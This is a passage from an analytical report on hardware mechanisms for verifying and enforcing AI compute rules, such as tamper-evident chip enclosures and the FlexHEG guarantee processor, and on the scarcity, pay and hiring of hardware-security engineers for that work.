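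A cheaper option is a case that only shows signs of tampering, backed by cameras and random inspections. Nuclear inspectors already use seals of this kind, though people have reportedly defeated some older ones. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with this option, and think a team could have a version ready for AI data centres within one to three years.

AI chips are hard to seal in a tamper-resistant enclosure because they produce so much heat. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which must escape through the enclosure wall without leaving a way for anything else to pass through. Air cooling requires holes in the wall, while liquid cooling requires either pipes through it or a closed loop inside with a heat exchanger at the boundary.

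The hardware also breaks. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians need to open machines that fail this often, but every authorised opening also gives an attacker an opportunity. Sealing each GPU separately requires a case fitted closely to one particular product. Sealing a whole rack is easier, but then one breach exposes 72 GPUs, and a few failures may force someone to open it. Spare GPUs inside the case would reduce the need for repairs. A false alarm, such as a fan's vibration setting off a sensor meant to detect drilling, could also destroy tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment.

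When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, made all four. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device, which largely determines whether the protection is worth having, as it does with key extraction.

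AI companies may pay for some of this work because they want to stop thieves from copying their models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Preventing theft overlaps only partly with enforcing rules on AI companies, though, because a company evading a rule would be the one attacking the hardware.

### The processor that enforces the rule

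An enclosure protects what is inside it but doesn't enforce anything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a design that adds a second processor for enforcement, called the guarantee processor. It sits in the enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read and encrypt the data going in and out and sign statements about that data. The tamper sensors work separately so that nobody can trigger them remotely through the guarantee processor.

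The main reason to use a separate security processor is that rival governments could more easily trust it. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the full design of a GPU, but it would lose little by publishing the design of a small security processor. Governments could study that design, pick finished chips at random, and scan them to check that they match. A small processor is also easier to secure. Baker and colleagues make a similar case for separate devices, arguing that security competes with speed on an AI chip and that fixing a flaw may mean delaying or replacing the whole product.

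Its location is a compromise between security and speed of deployment. Inside the AI chip, it could monitor the most activity and would be hardest to bypass, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that getting it into all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take roughly three or four more to displace the old ones. They prefer the network card, which carries traffic between servers. Modern network cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon fits its own cards, which suggests that a third party could supply one.

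A network card misses most of the data that GPUs in the same system exchange, because that data travels over Nvidia's own links. On an H100, these carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. Tapping the faster links would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. A network card can also read a GPU's memory directly, but a skilled owner might feed it false readings. Whether a retrofit is good enough depends largely on how hard that deception is, which Petrie and Aarne list as a question for further research.

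### A training cap from signature to shutdown

Suppose five governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that any three of them can change the limit. Their officials put the limit into a firmware update and sign it. Each guarantee processor hashes the update, checks the signatures against a stored list of public keys, and installs the update only if at least three different governments have signed it.

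An owner might not install a firmware update. To prevent this, the governments could add offline licensing. The chip would need a new licence every few months, and each licence would work only on recent firmware. The owner could load licences by hand, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

At the start of a training run, every GPU is switched off and on again to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero. The processor could count operations in several ways. The H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The guarantee processor could also read the instructions sent to the GPU, or estimate the count from power use. To catch false results, it could repeat a random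 sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of the 192 processing blocks in a Blackwell chip.

The counts then have to be combined across thousands of GPUs without counting any work twice. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each GPU kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. So each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every GPU whose work has fed into its data, and attaches the whole list to everything it sends. For each GPU on the list, the receiver keeps the higher of its own count and the one it received. A now has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million GPUs would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with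 the gigabytes that GPUs routinely exchange.

A developer could still cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model, and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processor would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or a trusted record showed that it had existed for, say, three months. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a developer would have to chain about ten runs together, which Petrie and Aarne calculate would take at least 30 months.

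When the total reaches 10²⁶, the guarantee processor halts the work. If it controls the only route for data in and out of the GPU, the owner can't continue without opening the enclosure, which sets off the sensors. A developer who stays under the limit gets a signed certificate that confirms this and reveals nothing else about the model.

Each part of this is familiar on its own; phones check signatures on updates, for example, and network cards encrypt traffic. It is uncertain whether the hardware can count operations that a hostile owner wants to hide, and whether the enclosure can keep that owner out. Even a perfect counter would miss some ways around the rule. Ansari mentions developers who use a large unreleased model to teach a smaller one, or who use more computing power when the model answers questions rather than during training.

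### The people each part needs

| Part | Skill | Equipment | Usual employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the enclosure wall | Mixed-signal electronics | Precision instruments, temperature chambers | Makers of sensors, payment terminals and security modules; defence contractors |
| The case and its cooling | Chip packaging, heat engineering | Assembly lines, X-ray machines, working AI servers | Chip factories, packaging firms, server makers |
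| Enclave and guarantee processor | Chip design, firmware | Design software, FPGA boards, then a factory run | Chipmakers, cloud companies, open-source chip projects |
| Proof that the logic is correct | Formal verification | Fast computers, specialist software | Chipmakers, design-software firms, universities |
| Attacks on the finished device | Side-channel and physical testing | From a workbench to a semiconductor laboratory | Smartcard industry, test laboratories, universities, intelligence agencies |
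| Counting and classifying workloads | Applied mathematics, GPU programming | Rented GPUs, programmable network cards | AI companies, universities |

Mixed-signal engineers build circuits that turn physical quantities, such as the capacitance of a wire, into digital data. For an enclosure, they have to build a circuit that can tell a change caused by drilling from one caused by heat and can run on a battery for years. Packaging engineers mount the silicon, connect it to the board and remove heat. They would have to fit the sensing layer around a product whose dimensions and power use change with each generation.

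Side-channel testers, who try to read keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions, can change a design before anyone builds it. Petrie once proposed scattering 10,000 tiny off-switches across a GPU, each with about 40,000 transistors, which together would use around 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few if each switch is to be protected against side-channel attacks, judging by what such protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals. Tripling the size of every switch would still use only 1.5% of the transistors, so the chip probably has room. The additional power use and years of design work may be harder to accept.

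Formal verification means proving mathematically that a circuit or program meets its specification for every possible input. Nvidia appears to do this for some of the security code on its GPUs, according to Petrie and Aarne. Formal verification suits a small guarantee processor much better than a whole GPU, because the work grows quickly with the complexity of the design. It also proves only what the specification covers, so a circuit whose logic has been proven correct may still leak its key through its power use. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help with this work, from identifying what needs protection to writing the properties that engineers then try to prove. Its case study is an AI accelerator design that Nvidia has made open source, so outsiders can examine it in a way they can't with an H100.

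Petrie and Aarne estimated the labour for a first version of FlexHEG with a case that only shows evidence of tampering. The case would take 2 to 10 person-years, and the guarantee processor 12 to 44, including a study of existing network cards. A reliable record of the GPU's calculations would take about 24, and software to check that record against the rules 4 to 14 or more. The total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, within a budget of $10 million to $100 million. The case and the processor, which need most of the hardware specialists, account for 14 to 54 person-years, or 5 to 18 people working for three years.

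The first version needs a small group of engineers with unusual skills, who would have to stay for several years. This estimate leaves out combining the parts, much of the outside testing, and manufacturing at scale. A case that destroys the chip would be a separate and larger project.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, sorted 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to being ready for use. Some appear more than once because a simple version is ready but a stronger one isn't.

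| Rating | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud usage records; workload classification with cooperative owners; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries; commercial attestation; external limits on cluster networks; controls on chipmaking supplies |
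| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip operation counting; enclave proof of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states; hardware off-switches; remote disabling; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Approval of training runs by several parties' keys; on-chip networking limits; remote disabling, as a political matter |

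The eight deployable mechanisms depend on records, meters, inspectors and law, and none requires a new feature on a chip. Almost all the mechanisms in the third row need the specialists described above, and Ansari finds that an international treaty would also need these mechanisms most.

The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and where sources disagreed Ansari chose the more cautious one. Some are already dated. The taxonomy appeared in April 2026, a month before Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence, so a basic software location check is now a product. The rating for enclaves was based partly on their inability to cover several GPUs, but Blackwell's enclaves can. The rating is probably still right, because proving what a whole cluster did and resisting physical attack are both still unsolved problems.

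Estimates of how long FlexHEG would take measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop mechanisms built into the chip, plus another four years for them to spread widely. A retrofit avoids waiting for the next generation of chips, but the owner can detach it more easily.

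In RAND's table of hardware-security challenges, Baker and colleagues list six. Two concern the industry's past behaviour. Security features have a mixed record, and companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. At the time, Nvidia offered no rewards for reporting flaws, and companies that did seldom paid more than $100,000, even for the most serious ones. The other four are inherent in the problem. Security measures slow chips down, the verifier may distrust the supplier, the chips' owner controls the building that houses them, and flaws in the silicon can't be patched.

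Money and better habits could fix the first two fairly quickly. A chipmaker could publish more documentation, pay larger rewards and send early samples to university laboratories without inventing anything. The other four need new designs, except for the building, which needs cameras and inspectors.

Baker and colleagues also list 14 open research and infrastructure problems. Five are clearly jobs for chip or electronics engineers: checking that a scanned chip matches its published design, producing open designs for secure boot and tamper protection, and building network taps, power sensors and tamper-proof server cases. Four are mostly software and mathematics, such as recognising code written to disguise a workload. The other five are largely organisational, including funding, pilot projects and persuading chipmakers to adopt the designs. Hiring more hardware engineers would therefore help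 with only part of the list, though solutions to the rest would be difficult to test without them.

Some of the remaining work is writing standards. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) described today's attestation and confidential computing as a patchwork and argued that governments can't require them until precise standards exist. Writing those standards takes engineers who are willing to sit on committees, but it doesn't require a laboratory.

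### Which skills are rarer than those for location checks

Location checks and enclosures both need chip designers, firmware engineers, cryptographers and security testers. Location checks also need people skilled in network measurement, which a graduate student can learn with a laptop and some rented servers.

The additional skills needed to build an enclosure are harder to find. Plenty of engineers know mixed-signal electronics or chip packaging, but few have used those skills to keep out a determined attacker. Just two companies made all the top-rated devices, which suggests how small that group is. Petrie and Aarne found hardly any public information about how those devices resist tampering, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy, and they mention rumours of more advanced work inside the US government. An outsider therefore can't learn the craft from papers alone, and someone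 who learned it on a classified project may not be free to use it elsewhere. Even most engineers with this experience would be new to cooling a 1,200-watt chip inside such an enclosure.

Side-channel testers are probably easier to find than enclosure engineers, because the smartcard industry has employed them for decades and universities train more of them. Formal verification specialists are also scarce, but they don't need a laboratory, and AI tools may help each of them do more work. Enclosure engineers have neither advantage, because they have to repeatedly build and break physical prototypes.

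Experience with ordinary security products may not fully transfer. Several of the security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said a treaty between rival states differs from the scenarios they usually work on. A bank that buys a security module trusts its manufacturer and wants the module to work. But under such a treaty, the chip's designer, manufacturer, owner and user might all be working together to defeat its security.

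## How many engineers work on this, and where the others are

The published counts of people working on compute governance are informal. Each comes from someone who knew the field, listed the people or organisations that came to mind, and allowed for error.

### The head counts

In an earlier count, from mid-2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that 10 to 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on compute governance and another 3 to 12 forecast AI progress with a focus on hardware. The guide's writer asked around, counted the known names and raised the top of the range to allow for uncertainty. The count includes only people who aim to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and who do the work directly. It therefore excludes a think tank's operations staff, and would exclude a firmware engineer who improves attestation because Nvidia's customers want it.

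Chaver later counted about 120 people, or 40 to 60 FTEs, working on five problems in the security of AI infrastructure. She estimated how many people at each organisation had contributed to a relevant project. Many of them work on the problem only part of the time.

| Problem | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting models and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
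| Authorisation to prevent misuse, including HEMs and FlexHEG | 2–10 |
| Secure compute verification | 20–30 |
| Using untrusted AI workers safely | 5–15 |
| Preventing and detecting rogue AI deployments | 1–5 |

There are six rows for five problems because theft and tampering have separate estimates. The ranges add up to 88–150 people, with a midpoint of 119.

Secure compute verification means proving what training or other work a data centre has done, and protecting the tools that prove it from tampering. The authorisation row covers FlexHEG and other HEMs, along with software measures such as checking customers' identities. Together, the two rows contain 22 to 40 people. Chaver's FTE total is between a third and a half of her headcount, so if the same ratio holds for these two rows, they amount to roughly 7 to 20 FTEs.

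Chaver says she probably missed independent and non-public research. A count made this way could easily miss the Nvidia engineers who wrote the company's location software.

The 2023 figure of 10 to 20 FTEs and Chaver's 40 to 60 cover different work, so they don't show that the field has tripled. The 2023 figure includes policy analysts who study export controls but not engineers who protect Anthropic's models from thieves, and Chaver's does the reverse. Chaver's two closest rows contain 7 to 20 FTEs, which is similar to the 2023 figure, but they leave out most policy research, so they don't show that the field stayed the same size. Even if those two ranges did cover the same work, they would be consistent with anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds to a doubling.

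Neither count separates engineers from everyone else. 80,000 Hours describes research as the most common role for a hardware expert in this field, which means interviewing specialists, writing policy briefs and advising colleagues. It also notes that some aspects of AI hardware have no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk. Three years later, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya, 2026) described the field as still "tiny". It reports on a verification workshop that drew about 40 people from companies, think tanks and universities.

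If half of the 22 to 40 people in Chaver's two rows are engineers, there are 11 to 20 engineers, many of them part-time. Half is a guess, and probably too high for hardware specialists, since much verification work is software. Work on the case and processor of a first FlexHEG could occupy all of these engineers, since Petrie and Aarne's estimate works out to 5 to 18 people for three years.

### Where the other hardware engineers work

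American companies and agencies employ far more hardware engineers than this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers* reports 76,800 jobs in 2024, divided as follows. The numbers for each industry are calculated from the published percentages.

| Employer's industry | Share | Approximate jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 21% | 16,100 |
| Research and development | 17% | 13,100 |
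| Computer systems design and related services | 16% | 12,300 |
| Federal government | 7% | 5,400 |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 4% | 3,100 |
| All others | 35% | 26,900 |

The occupation covers people who design, build and test processors, memory and circuit boards, with no separate category for security. The industry categories don't match the relevant employers well either. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and defence contractors aren't listed as groups, and universities are somewhere in the last row. The federal government's 5,400 includes engineers who design and test equipment unrelated to chip security, so it can't be read as a count of chip-security engineers.

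Counting by occupation therefore gives an upper limit. CSET similarly criticizes counts of the AI workforce, which often combine people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs. The count of hardware engineers may also miss some relevant people, because an employer could reasonably classify a firmware engineer as a software developer.

Few universities seem to teach hardware security, which gives some idea of how small the specialism is. Fewer than 7% of electrical and computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florida register for its introductory hardware-security course each year, according to *Bringing Hardware Security Education to All* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), even though Florida is unusually strong in the subject. *An Evidence-Based Curriculum Initiative for Hardware Reverse Engineering Education* (Walendy, Weber and colleagues, 2024)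 identified 13 hardware-security courses at nine institutions through a search of the research literature. Five of the courses were at Florida. The search relied mainly on courses described in papers, so the true number is higher.

If between 2% and 7% of American hardware engineers specialise in security, there are about 1,500 to 5,400 of them. Nobody has measured that share, and a student who takes one course may never work in the field, so the estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. It also excludes the smartcard industry and universities in Europe, and anyone who does this work under another job title. Still, a pool in the low thousands is about a hundred times larger than the group working on AI governance. Hiring 18 engineers for FlexHEG would take just over 1% of the pool, even at the low estimate of 1,500.

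The pool is much smaller for some skills. The engineers who know how to build a top-rated enclosure may number in the dozens, so an employer who needs one could search among thousands of hardware-security engineers and find hardly anyone qualified.

### What forecasts of a chip-worker shortage measure

Much larger numbers appear in the debate over American chip manufacturing. In the best-known forecast, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2023) expected the industry's workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, and estimated that 67,000 of the new jobs could go unfilled if students kept completing degrees at the current rate. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) breaks the shortfall down into 26,400 technicians, 27,300 engineers and 13,400 computer scientists.

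A newer analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey puts the possible gap higher, at 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030, according to *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee*, an announcement from SEMI, another chip-industry association. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* reports that the industry will need about 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. About 74% of the demand is for manufacturing-related occupations.

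Technicians who maintain etching machines and most of the engineers in these forecasts can't test whether a GPU leaks its key. A process engineer, for example, works on the steps that turn a silicon wafer into chips with few defects. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a CSET study of American chip factories, deliberately excludes companies that only design chips, which employ many of the engineers relevant to AI governance.

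The forecasts also assume that people won't change their behaviour. SIA compared future jobs with the current rate of degree completion. If wages rise, more students may choose the subject, engineers may move from other industries, and companies may automate some of the work. The projected gap helps colleges plan, but it doesn't establish that employers will be unable to hire. Karsten and Koslosky describe a ten-day technician course in Arizona that more than 900 people completed. Many of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work because local employers had slowed their hiring.

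The factory boom could still affect AI governance indirectly. Chip companies competing for electrical engineers will offer them higher salaries, including the few who know security, and think tanks would then have to pay more to employ them. We can't calculate how much more from a forecast of 157,000 missing workers.

### How to tell a shortage from a low offer

An employer may be unable to fill a job because very few people can do it, or because those who can have better options. Diana Gehlhaus, a workforce researcher at CSET, distinguishes these cases in *The reality of America’s AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill. In an economic skills shortage, too few people have the skill, often because it takes a long time to acquire. A local shortage affects one organisation or place. Its causes can include below-market pay, poor hiring practices, limited prospects for promotion or a job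 description that hardly anyone fits.

CSET tested employers' complaints of a general AI talent shortage against employment and wages by occupation between 2015 and 2019, and found that they were true of only a small part of the workforce. Employment and wages increased extremely fast for computer and information research scientists, whose work requires years of advanced study, so demand had probably grown faster than supply. Software developers and data scientists were also in high demand, but universities were producing more of them. CSET found no notable gap for project managers or user interface designers.

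The economist David Autor said in Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021) that every hot new field produces a scramble for experts, but most AI tools don't take years to learn. By contrast, he said, surgeons and nuclear engineers take so long to train that their supply rises five to ten years after demand does.

Hardware security engineers seem closer to nuclear engineers than to data scientists in how long they take to train. In a 2023 BIS survey reported by Karsten and Koslosky, chip manufacturers said that engineers without semiconductor experience typically need one to two years of extra training. Learning security takes further training. Walendy and colleagues surveyed 68 people at two specialist events about reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's design by examining it. On a five-point scale, respondents rated independent learning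 (4.07) and learning on the job (3.79) as more important than university study (2.91). They considered the lack of mentors the greatest obstacle to entering the field, ahead of expensive tools and the lack of courses.

A shortage of mentors limits growth, and money can't quickly fix it because a beginner can't become a mentor in a year. The same survey suggests a shortage of mid-career engineers. Thirty respondents had up to three years' experience and 18 had at least ten, but only 12 fell in between. A sample of 68 conference-goers proves little about the whole workforce. But Chaver also lists mid-career security engineers first among the people most lacking for her five problems, and they may be the hardest to find anywhere.

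Hossain and colleagues are trying to increase the supply of engineers by adding short security exercises to courses that every computer engineering student already takes, so that colleges don't each need a specialist instructor. For example, students learn to reverse-engineer a small program or protect a password check that leaks information. The exercises leave out fault injection, such as disturbing a chip's voltage during a check, because it needs equipment and background that a first course lacks. Testing AI chips requires this kind of attack, so these students would still have years of learning ahead.

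Wages are a second sign, though only for the whole occupation. Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates suggest that the median pay of American computer hardware engineers rose about 12% between May 2023 and May 2024. Estimated employment fell from 82,660 to 76,800, although the two figures come from different statistical programmes and aren't strictly comparable. A tight supply would produce this pattern, but it could also happen if employers cut their lower-paid jobs, which would raise the median without anyone getting a raise. The evidence for electrical engineers, whom many chip jobs require, is less suggestive of scarcity. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) notes that they earn significantly less on average than software engineers.

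Unfilled posts are the sign of a shortage that employers mention most, and the hardest to interpret. Karsten and Koslosky report that 5% of engineering positions in the chip industry were vacant in 2022. They also found that industry representatives were telling Congress about the same shortages in 1999. Restrictive visas may explain why the complaint has lasted 27 years, as the industry argues. But the study also describes company practices that employers could change themselves: hiring in booms and laying people off in slumps, offering technical experts no clear path to promotion, and allowing less flexible working than software firms.

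There is no vacancy rate for hardware-security engineers, and one would mean little for public-interest employers. A think tank whose only such position is open has a vacancy rate of 100%. It would be more informative to know how many qualified people applied, how many turned down an offer and what those people did instead.

Of the three signs, only the long training time is visible in the speciality itself. It makes a real scarcity plausible, particularly of experienced people. But compute governance needs perhaps 20 or 30 more engineers, out of a pool in the low thousands, and a determined employer can hire that few even during a national shortage. If a think tank matched Nvidia's offer and still couldn't find a firmware engineer, that would be strong evidence of a skills shortage. Failing to find someone to design a tamper-resistant enclosure would be much less surprising.

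## Why think tanks and non-profits struggle to hire them

Think tanks and non-profits offer hardware-security engineers much less pay than AI companies do. Engineers might also turn a job down because of the work itself or the risk to their careers, or they might never hear about the job. Pay is the easiest of these causes to document because many employers publish it.

### Pay

The best-paid jobs are at AI companies. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect* is an undated advertisement for someone to help design secure chips with the company's silicon teams and outside factories. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) is a job finding flaws in firmware and attestation systems. NVIDIA's *Senior Security Architect* (2026) involves designing the root of trust, the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on.

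Two start-ups offer work closer to compute governance. TamperSec, which makes secure enclosures for AI hardware, advertised for an electronic engineer in London or San Francisco. A recruiter, Recruiting from Scratch, advertised the role of *Founding Member of Technical Staff (Hardware)* at an unnamed company that protects AI data centres with FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

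The closest match among think-tank job adverts is IAPS's *Researchers / Senior Researchers* (2025). IAPS was hiring for compute policy and, among technical candidates, preferred those who had worked on semiconductors, AI chip design or secure data centres. RAND's *AI Security/Biosecurity Engineer, Center AI, Security, and Technology* (2025) is for software engineers, but it shows roughly what a large think tank pays technical staff.

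| Employer | Job | Place and date | Salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hardware security architect | US, remote; undated | $293,000–490,000 | 10+ years |
| Anthropic | Offensive hardware-security engineer | San Francisco, New York or Seattle; July 2026 | $320,000–405,000 | 8+ years preferred |
| Client of Recruiting from Scratch | Founding hardware engineer | San Francisco; undated | $200,000–500,000 | 4+ years |
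| NVIDIA | Senior security architect | Five US cities; July 2026 | $184,000–356,500 | 8+ years |
| RAND | AI security or biosecurity engineer | US, several cities or remote; December 2025 | $118,500–261,400 | 5+ years, less with a higher degree |
| IAPS | Senior researcher, compute policy | Remote; August 2025 | $111,000–220,000 | 5+ years |
| IAPS | Researcher, compute policy | Remote; August 2025 | $60,000–110,000 | 1+ year |
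| TamperSec | Electronic engineer | San Francisco; undated | $120,000–150,000 | No minimum |
| TamperSec | Electronic engineer | London; undated | £45,000–65,000 | No minimum |

The midpoint of Anthropic's range is $362,500, about 2.2 times the midpoint for a senior researcher at IAPS. The gap with chipmakers is smaller. The lower of the two levels in NVIDIA's range, $184,000 to $287,500, overlaps heavily with the $167,300 to $261,400 that RAND offers its most senior technical visitors. NVIDIA's *Senior Hardware Security Architect* (2026), a GPU job, starts at $152,000. The AI-chip start-up Positron offered a base salary of $200,000 to $300,000 in *Hardware Security Architect, Principal*. On salary alone, RAND could compete for some engineers at chip companies. But NVIDIA and OpenAI also give their engineers shares, which a non-profit cannot do.

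The recruiter's salary range is the hardest to rely on. The start-up had raised $3 million, so one engineer paid $500,000 would use up a sixth of that every year. The start-up also offered 0.5% to 2.5% of the company, and most founding engineers would probably have to accept a lower salary in return for the shares.

TamperSec's London salaries are about half its San Francisco ones, at $1.30 to the pound. In London it offered a business development lead £10,000 more than an electronic engineer, but in San Francisco it offered the lead $10,000 less. One small company's pay scale proves little, but the difference is consistent with rival employers bidding harder for engineers in California. A non-profit with a London office may find engineers more affordable.

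Matching AI companies' salaries would be expensive but not unreasonable. Raising 20 engineers' salaries from the midpoint of IAPS's senior range to the midpoint of Anthropic's would cost about $4 million a year. For comparison, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to award $2 million to $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* (2025).

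Longview also considered a grant of $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would build a working FlexHEG within two or three years. At Anthropic's midpoint salary, $10 million would pay for about 28 person-years, with nothing left for equipment. At TamperSec's San Francisco midpoint, it would pay for 74. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the case and guarantee processor would take 14 to 54 person-years, so a team on TamperSec's pay could finish them even at the high estimate, while a team on Anthropic's pay could finish only if the work took about 28 person-years or less.

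Even with a generous donor, a think tank may not want to pay an engineer twice what their manager earns. IAPS sets salaries with a formula based on experience and location, and RAND lists "internal equity" among the factors in its offers. These policies are fair to existing staff, but they make it hard to outbid Anthropic for one person.

The advertisements establish that the pay gap exists. They don't show how many engineers have turned down a think tank because of it.

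### What the engineer would do all day

A compute-policy researcher at IAPS writes memos, answers officials' requests and talks to government agencies, AI companies and other think tanks. Senior researchers also lead projects and speak at conferences. An engineer who has spent ten years designing circuits could use that knowledge to check a manufacturer's claim or explain why a proposal won't work, but would rarely design anything.

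Companies can offer much more hands-on work. OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* will be responsible for the security of the company's own AI hardware and work alongside the people designing its next chips. At Anthropic, an engineer who finds a flaw in firmware also has to make sure that the fix reaches the machines and stays there. Someone at a think tank who found the same flaw could report it and hope that the manufacturer acted. A think tank is also unlikely to have the equipment to look for flaws by disturbing a chip's voltage or measuring its radio emissions.

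Chaver found a similar imbalance across the field. Several policy institutes, including RAND and IAPS, could take on more people, but there was often no organisation to build what they proposed. Her account fits the jobs on offer, though she calls her investigation relatively shallow and works for a funder that invites people to start such organisations.

Chaver suggests three forms these organisations could take. A non-profit research group could develop technology and give it away. A consultancy such as Amodo Design could build prototypes to a client's specification, so that policymakers could see the idea working and another company could later manufacture it. A start-up such as Irregular could develop security products and sell them.

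Chaver likes start-ups because they have to persuade someone to adopt what they build. But customers may only want protection against ordinary thieves, while a governance mechanism has to withstand a hostile state. A start-up could therefore do well without ever building something secure enough for governance.

Engineers outside the chipmakers also have less control over whether anyone uses their work. Longview Philanthropy acknowledges that major chipmakers may design and manufacture any HEMs that reach the market. An engineer whose last design went into a million chips might be disappointed to build a demonstration that Nvidia may ignore. This is a plausible but undocumented reason to stay in industry.

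A few employers now offer laboratory work. One is Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), a non-profit in Washington that relies on philanthropy and builds secure infrastructure for advanced AI. Its director, Gabriel Kulp, previously studied HEMs as a fellow at RAND. *Gabriel Kulp*, an earlier biography from the research training programme MATS, says he was starting to build and test prototypes at RAND. MATS now places fellows with him at ISL. According to MATS's *ISL*, they have access to an experimental platform for studying side channels, and earlier fellows worked out what a GPU was running from signals it leaked.

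Other jobs are at companies. Lucid Computing, for example, has advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for a hardware engineer to work on attestation and collaborate with chipmakers. Engineers who want to build things for compute governance have some choice, but most established public-interest employers still mainly need people who write.

### Too many requirements for one person

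Mid-career security engineers are at the top of Chaver's list of missing people, ideally ones from a leading AI company, a large cloud company or national security. Next are people with deep experience of AI systems, including the hardware, and then people who can write standards or persuade officials and companies to adopt them. A policy institute often wants one person who has all of these qualifications and also understands catastrophic risks.

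RAND's advertisement for visiting AI security residents has a long list of criteria, including defending against sophisticated, persistent hackers, familiarity with GPUs and data-centre design, experience of government cybersecurity policy, and experience of advising people without technical training. The Future of Life Institute, in a post on the job site Remote Rocketship, asked for strong hardware and software skills, at least three years of project management, and strong alignment with the mission of making frontier AI safe. It offered pay competitive with other technical non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, a much lower standard than matching OpenAI's pay.

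Together, these requirements can leave almost nobody, even though each is reasonable. Suppose there are 3,000 hardware-security engineers in the United States, within the rough range of 1,500 to 5,400 estimated earlier. If half have enough experience, 1,500 remain. If one in ten of those can write and brief well enough for a policy job, 150 remain. If one in ten of those is worried enough about AI to change careers, 15 remain, and some of them may turn down the salary.

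These fractions are guesses, and the traits probably overlap. An engineer who worries about AI is more likely than a colleague to have read about policy and tried writing about it, so the true number could be several times higher. Still, the calculation shows how much an employer gains by dropping a requirement. If a policy analyst did the writing and the engineer only had to explain things to the analyst, the pool would grow from 15 candidates to 150.

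80,000 Hours says governance knowledge is especially valuable in a hardware expert but not necessary. TamperSec asked for solid experience of circuit design but treated knowledge of secure hardware and tamper detection as a bonus, so it could hire an ordinary electronic engineer and teach them the speciality. This would work less well for a think tank with no senior engineer to do the teaching.

Concern about AI risk is a harder requirement to drop. 80,000 Hours warns that well-meant hardware work can do harm, for instance by making AI chips cheaper or by creating monitoring tools that a bad actor could exploit, so an employer has reason to want staff who will notice such problems. Still, the qualifications in Anthropic's hardware-security job advertisement include nothing about AI risk or policy. A non-profit might also be able to hire a circuit designer without that background if colleagues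 who had more of it chose the projects.

Some think-tank jobs favour people already in the field. In its September 2026 listing for a *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, IAPS gave more weight to fluency in AI governance and technical AI safety than to experience in a particular domain. That suited the job, which wasn't about chips, but an engineer from a chip company would have struggled to compete for it against someone who had spent two years reading about AI risk.

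### The risk of leaving industry

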